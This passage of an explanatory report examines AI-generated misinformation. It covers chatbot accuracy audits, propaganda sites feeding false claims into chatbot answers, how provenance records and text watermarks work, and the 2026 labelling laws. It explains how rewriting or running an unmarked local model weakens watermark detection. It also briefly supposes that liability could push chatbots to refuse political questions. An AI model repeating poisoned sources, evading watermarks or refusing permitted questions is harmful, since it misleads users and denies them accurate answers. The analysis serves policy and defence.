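Full Fact doesn't give the total number of answers in its account of the errors, so the 39 can't be used to calculate an error rate. The reporters also chose hard cases, because they asked about each claim before their own correction was available. But that is when people are most likely to ask. Someone careful enough to check the picture of the funeral with a chatbot may become more certain that it is real.

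Propaganda can also enter a chatbot's answers from the websites it draws on. In *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported that ten leading AI tools repeated false claims from the pro-Kremlin Pravda network 33% of the time. Full Fact found a smaller example, in which a Gemini model linked to fake news articles as evidence for its false claim that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs.

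This is the best observed case for FLI's decision to join propaganda and untruth in one phrase. Unlike the chatbot's makers, the Pravda network's operators intend to mislead, but readers receive the same false claim from both. The case is also the most serious difficulty for the sceptics, because propagandists no longer have to attract readers to their own sites if a popular chatbot repeats their claims. But an audit that looks for particular falsehoods doesn't measure how often ordinary users encounter them. Most people never ask a chatbot about the subjects that the Pravda network lies about, and Full Fact's later results suggest that current chatbots handle familiar falsehoods fairly well.

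### From use to belief

More people now get news from chatbots. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) cites the Reuters Institute's international survey, in which 10% of respondents used chatbots for news, up from 7% a year earlier. The share is higher in the UK, where Ofcom found that 21% of adults had used AI for news in the past month, including 37% of those aged 25 to 34. Many more people see AI answers without opening a chatbot. Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries* (2026) reports that 60% of US adults read the AI summaries at the top of search results.

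If the EBU and BBC's accuracy figure still held, someone who asked a chatbot one news question a week would get about ten answers a year with a significant error. That is a rough upper estimate for a current chatbot, since the models have improved and the audit included many difficult questions. Even so, ten would be a lot for someone who reads mainstream news and would otherwise see very little misinformation.

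People may see a false answer without believing it, and surveys disagree about how much people trust these tools. In BBC research, just over a third of UK adults said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately, as did almost half of those under 35. Ofcom, however, found that people who got news from AI and other new platforms rated it much less accurate and trustworthy than people who used television, radio and print rated theirs. Both surveys relied on what people said about their trust, which laboratory studies have found to be a poor predictor of whether they follow a chatbot's advice. None of the audits tracked whether users checked, believed or acted on an answer.

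Overall trust in news has fallen to 37% in the Reuters Institute's survey, its lowest level since 2015. Some of FLI's signatories feared that AI would have this effect, as did Bender and Hanna. But trust can fall for many reasons, including political division and anger at particular newspapers, and the survey can't separate these from the effect of chatbots. In the BBC's research, 42% of adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its reporting contained errors, which suggests that AI mistakes could contribute to the decline even when the original reporting is accurate.

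Short posts are the largest gap in this evidence. Dolezal and colleagues excluded any page whose longest paragraph had fewer than 100 words, partly because detectors become unreliable on short texts, and Visokay and colleagues set a minimum of 500 characters. Comments like those the "Sneer Review" operatives wrote about the Taiwanese game would fall below both limits. A campaign to fake widespread public opinion would consist mostly of comments that short, so the web surveys would miss it even if it were succeeding.

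## The remedies each side proposed and what became of them

The detectors in the web surveys estimate from a text's style whether a machine wrote it. FLI called for "provenance and watermarking systems", which would add firmer evidence to content as software generated it. The four writers of the reply endorsed this, though they overstated how far "Stochastic Parrots" had already proposed it. The two techniques have different weaknesses.

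### How a provenance record works

A provenance record is a signed note inside a file. Suppose someone uses an image generator to make a picture of a flooded high street. The software adds a note of the tool and the time, and calculates a hash, a short string of characters that would change if anyone altered a single pixel. It then signs the note and the hash with the company's secret key. A newspaper that receives the picture can recalculate the hash and check the signature with the matching public key. If both checks succeed, the newspaper knows whose software made the picture and that nobody has changed it since.

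Anyone can remove the record by taking a screenshot, which copies the picture without it, so a missing record proves nothing. Text is even harder to label, because a paragraph pasted into a comment box has nowhere to store a record.

### How a text watermark works

A text watermark is a pattern in the choice of words, so it survives copying and pasting. John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland described the best-known version in "A Watermark for Large Language Models", two months before FLI's letter. Coyne (2023), in *Using AI to cheat*, connected their method with FLI's request. In simplified form, it works like this:

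1. Before the model picks a word, the software uses the previous word and a secret key to split the vocabulary at random into two halves. One half is the secret list for that position.
2. The software slightly raises the probability of every word on the list, and the model picks a word as usual.
3. The software makes a new list for the next word, and so on to the end of the text.
4. To test a text later, someone with the key reconstructs the list for each position and counts how many of the words are on it.

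A person who doesn't know the lists will hit them about half the time. In 200 words that means about 100 hits, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{200 \times 0.5 \times 0.5} = \sqrt{50}$, or about 7. If a text has 140 hits, then

$$z = \frac{140 - 100}{\sqrt{50}} \approx 5.7,$$

so the count is 5.7 standard deviations above what chance would give. Unmarked text would score that high about once in 130 million tries. Readers notice nothing, because each word was already a plausible choice.

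The test needs a fairly long text. In a comment of 20 words, the same 70% share is 14 hits, which is only 1.8 standard deviations above the expected 10. Ordinary writing would have at least that many hits about one time in 17. The watermark is therefore hardest to detect in short comments, which are mostly what a fake crowd would post.

Rewriting weakens the mark too. If a campaigner rewrites the second half of the 200 words himself, the expected count falls from 140 to 120, and $z$ falls to 2.8. A platform that treated 120 hits as proof would wrongly flag nearly 3,000 of every million human-written texts of that length. Some sentences can hardly carry a mark. "The capital of Australia is" has one correct continuation, so favouring other words would make the answer worse. A campaigner who runs a free model on his own computer can also skip the second step.

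Even a perfect label would show only where content came from, not whether it is true. The invented story about President Zelenskyy's yachts would carry no label if a person wrote it, and readers used to labels might take a missing one as a sign of reliability.

### Labelling law in late 2026

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026. It places duties on providers, who develop AI systems, and deployers, the organisations and professionals who use them. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) sets out the main ones. Providers must put machine-readable marks in the text, images, audio and video that their systems generate. Deployers must visibly label deepfakes, as well as AI-generated text on matters of public interest if nobody has reviewed or edited it. People must also know when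 they are talking to a chatbot.

The EU postponed one of these duties at the last moment by amending the Act with the Digital Omnibus on AI, which EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, lists as published on 24 July 2026. Systems already on the market before 2 August now have until 2 December to start marking their output, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). Newer systems had to comply at once, and deployers got no extra time. So in October 2026 a company that publishes a deepfake has to label it, even if the older system that generated it does not yet have to mark its output. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* adds that content already in circulation before August does not have to be marked retroactively.

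A voluntary code of practice, published in June, sets out how companies can comply. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) describes the final version. In most cases one kind of mark isn't dependable enough alone, so providers must use at least two, and they must digitally sign and time-stamp any metadata. Free-form text can't carry metadata, so it needs just a watermark, and only if it is longer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words. Providers must also offer a way to detect their marks, generally for free. By 2 February 2027 they must make their watermark detectors work together, so that fact-checkers don't have to try every company's tool.

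Most readers won't be able to use these detectors for text. The law firm PLMJ reports that the code restricts the less reliable methods, such as watermark detection in free-form text, to specialists. That may be sensible, since a member of the public could easily misread a score of 2.8. But under the reply's proposal, it should "always be clear when we are encountering synthetic media", and a mark that only specialists can read doesn't achieve that.

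The exemption for reviewed text further limits which text must carry a visible label. A publisher who relies on it must name the person with editorial responsibility and document how review works, but doesn't have to record each review. "Stochastic Parrots" proposed a similar test when it asked whether anyone was accountable for the truth of a system's output. The exemption suits an honest newspaper whose editor checks a machine's draft, but it also lets a partisan site publish machine-written propaganda without a label if a named editor approves it. Operators of a covert campaign like DC Weekly would probably ignore the rule anyway, even though fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover (Faegre Drinker, 2026). The hidden marks matter more in their case because the model's supplier adds them whether or not the customer is honest.

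California's 2024 AI Transparency Act applies to generative systems with more than a million monthly users. A 2025 amendment moved its start to the same day as Article 50. China's labelling measures, issued by its internet regulator and three other bodies, took effect earlier.

| | EU, Article 50 | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 August 2026; 2 December for marks from older systems | 2 August 2026 | 1 September 2025 |
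| Hidden marks | Text, images, audio and video | Images, audio and video | Files of all these kinds, in their metadata |
| Visible labels | Deepfakes; unreviewed text on matters of public interest | Providers must offer users the option | Content that could confuse the public |
| Platforms that carry the content | No duty in this article | Large ones must show provenance data from 2027 | Must check for marks and add labels |

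California's law leaves out text, the only thing the models in "Stochastic Parrots" produced. Of the three laws, China's does the most to regulate distribution, which Kapoor and Narayanan thought was the hard part for a propagandist. If a Chinese platform finds no mark on a post but detects other signs of machine generation, it must label the post as suspected synthetic content. None of the three laws makes the label depend on whether the content is true. Article 50 of the EU law "requires transparency about AI", as Paul Weiss writes in *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content*, so a company can publish a labelled falsehood without breaking it.

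Neither FLI nor the reply should be credited with these laws. The European Commission's *Guidelines on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* does justify Article 50 by the risk of misinformation and by trust in the "information ecosystem", a phrase the reply also used. But the 2021 draft of the AI Act already required companies to tell people when they were dealing with a machine, and California had passed a narrower law on bots that took effect in 2019. FLI pointed out both in *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), a policy brief published two weeks after its letter became public. EU lawmakers added the duty to mark output later, when many people were asking for it.

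### Limits on training and computing power

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) did not get the pause it proposed. On 30 May 2023, it wrote in *FLI on "A Statement on AI Risk" and Next Steps* that there had been "no hint of a pause, or even a slowdown", and that competition had intensified.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) proposed in its brief that governments let a company use large amounts of specialised computing power only after it had completed a thorough risk assessment. Sellers of chips and cloud services would have to identify their customers, and the chips' built-in software would alert regulators to large unauthorised training runs. FLI chose computing power because officials can measure it more easily than talent, data or algorithms, and because few companies supply the chips. According to an estimate in the brief, training GPT-4 took about eight times as much computation as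 training the next largest model, so very few companies would come near a limit.

A propagandist would not use nearly that much computation either, because generating text with a finished model takes a tiny fraction of what training it does. Like the pause, these rules could affect only future models, for instance if an assessment found that a planned one would be unusually good at disinformation. The EU has adopted a mild version of the idea. Under the AI Act, a company whose model took more than $10^{25}$ operations to train must generally assess and reduce the model's wider risks, but doesn't need permission to train it.

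### Disclosure, accountability and a say

The reply's demands apply more directly to systems people already use. DAIR's statement called for companies to "document and disclose the training data and model architectures". OpenAI had published neither for GPT-4. FLI opened its brief with a similar complaint from Catelijne Muller, a European AI policy expert, who said nobody outside the companies knew what the systems were trained on. But none of the brief's seven recommendations would require companies to publish their training data. FLI preferred to have independent auditors test and certify systems before release.

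Access to training data would help outsiders explain some falsehoods. If a chatbot repeats claims from the Pravda network, researchers could check whether the network's articles were in the data. They could also count how many facts appear only once, which Kalai and colleagues use to estimate how often a newly trained model will be wrong. But many chatbots also search the web while answering, and a list of training data wouldn't include what they find there. Propagandists could also use the list to learn which sites are worth imitating. Access to the architecture would help much less, because nobody can tell from the number of layers in a model whether its answer about honey is safe.

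The AI Act meets part of this demand. It requires companies to publish a summary of the content they used to train general-purpose models, but most of the technical detail goes to regulators and business customers on request.

Holding builders accountable for outputs would affect accidental falsehood most. If a chatbot falsely accuses a councillor of fraud and the company has to pay her for the damage, it has a reason to prevent such errors in the product it sells today. The four didn't specify whether they wanted lawsuits, fines or something else. FLI had also listed "liability for AI-caused harm" in its letter, and was more specific in its brief, where it proposed strict liability for developers of general-purpose systems. The councillor then wouldn't have to prove that the company had been careless. If the developer had authorised another firm to use the model, she could claim the full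 amount from either of them.

The two sides were much closer on accountability for harm than the coverage of the pause suggested, although they described the problem differently. In its brief, FLI asked whether a harmful decision was the fault of the developer, the deployer, the owner, the user "or the AI system itself". The four who replied to the letter would have objected to the last option, since they had written that accountability lies "not with the artifacts but with their builders", but FLI's actual recommendation was consistent with their view.

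Liability works badly for falsehoods that harm many people slightly. Someone who gets a wrong death toll from a chatbot loses almost nothing and won't sue. FLI tried to cover such cases by including harm to "communities, and society", but a court would struggle to put a price on a small loss of trust in the news. Companies might also respond to liability by making their chatbots refuse questions about politicians, which would cut accurate answers along with false ones.

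The demand that affected people should "have a say" is about who decides, so its effect on false content would depend on what those people chose. Gig workers and artists might reasonably put pay and copyright first. Speakers of less common languages, whom chatbots may serve badly, might ask companies to improve accuracy in their language before offering a product in it. The reply didn't propose a body or procedure through which these groups could decide.

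### False content in FLI's later proposals

FLI gave false content more attention in its April 2023 brief than it had in the letter. In the second sentence of the brief's introduction, it wrote that AI systems can already create misinformation and fakes that "degrade the shared factual foundations of society". In the letter, it had raised the issue as a question about a future choice.

The brief also clarifies what FLI meant by watermarking, distinguishing two kinds. The first hides a signature in the model itself, so that a company can prove who was responsible if the model is stolen or leaked, as Meta's LLaMA was in March 2023. FLI wanted governments to make this kind compulsory. The second kind marks content, and for this FLI asked only for research funding and standards, so that "a reasonable person" could tell whether something online was synthetic. The reply therefore asked for more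 than FLI did on labelling content. FLI did want every government to require chatbots to disclose that they are machines.

The last set of recommendations begins with the need to distinguish real media from synthetic media, and facts from "hallucinations". Provenance standards help only with identifying synthetic media. FLI came closer to addressing hallucinations by proposing that AI systems have a legal duty to put the user's interests first. One of its examples is a system that, when asked for news, offers only outlets with a particular viewpoint. This is the hidden slant that Alessandro Perilli described to the MIT students, which a label on the text would not reveal. Bender had objected to the word "loyal" in the letter because it suggests a sentient being. In the brief, FLI used "loyalty" in the legal sense that applies to a financial adviser, and left the human adviser responsible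 for any breach.

In October 2023, FLI and Encode Justice, a youth movement, wrote to eight members of Congress. Their letter, *AI Licensing for a Better Future*, still listed disinformation, along with "democratic erosion", among the challenges that AI already posed, and rejected the "false choice" between present harms and future catastrophes. They also asked lawmakers to listen more to civil society, academics and the public, and less to industry. The four had made a similar demand, though they had been warier of academics.

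Disinformation plays a smaller part in the two groups' proposals. They wanted a federal licence for advanced systems, with independent tests for bias, discrimination, behavioural manipulation and catastrophic risks. They didn't include disinformation in their examples of what to test for, or mention watermarks or labels in their joint letter. A licensing body might still have considered false content, because developers would have had to show that their systems were "reliable".

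By 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had a different main demand. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and the public strongly supports it. The statement's short introduction mentions lost jobs, lost freedoms, national security and extinction, but not false content of any kind. A statement with a single demand leaves out most things, so the omission is weak evidence that FLI had stopped caring about the subject.

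*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* is a better test because it contains more than 30 principles. FLI announced it in March 2026, and its signatories range from Yoshua Bengio to Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist. The declaration does not contain the words "misinformation", "disinformation" or "propaganda", but it includes a stronger version of the remedy in FLI's 2023 brief. Under the heading "Bot-or-Not Labeling", the signatories say that AI-generated content must carry a clear label if people could reasonably mistake it for human work. Under another principle, AI should identify itself as artificial and never claim experiences it lacks.

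Much of the rest could have appeared in the reply. The signatories oppose AI monopolies, want companies to describe their systems' abilities honestly, and say that AI must not become a "liability shield" for the people who deploy it. In a supplement, the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American trade unions, calls for copyright protection and stronger labour rights, and rejects the idea that AI adoption is inevitable.

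FLI's publicity for the declaration emphasised other themes. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement of Shared Principles on AI* (2026) reported that the two most popular principles in FLI's polling were that humanity must stay in control (83% support) and that companies must not exploit children through emotional attachment to AI (77%). A clearly labelled chatbot that gave voters the wrong election date would satisfy the principle on labelling and breach only a general requirement that AI be "transparent, accountable, reliable".
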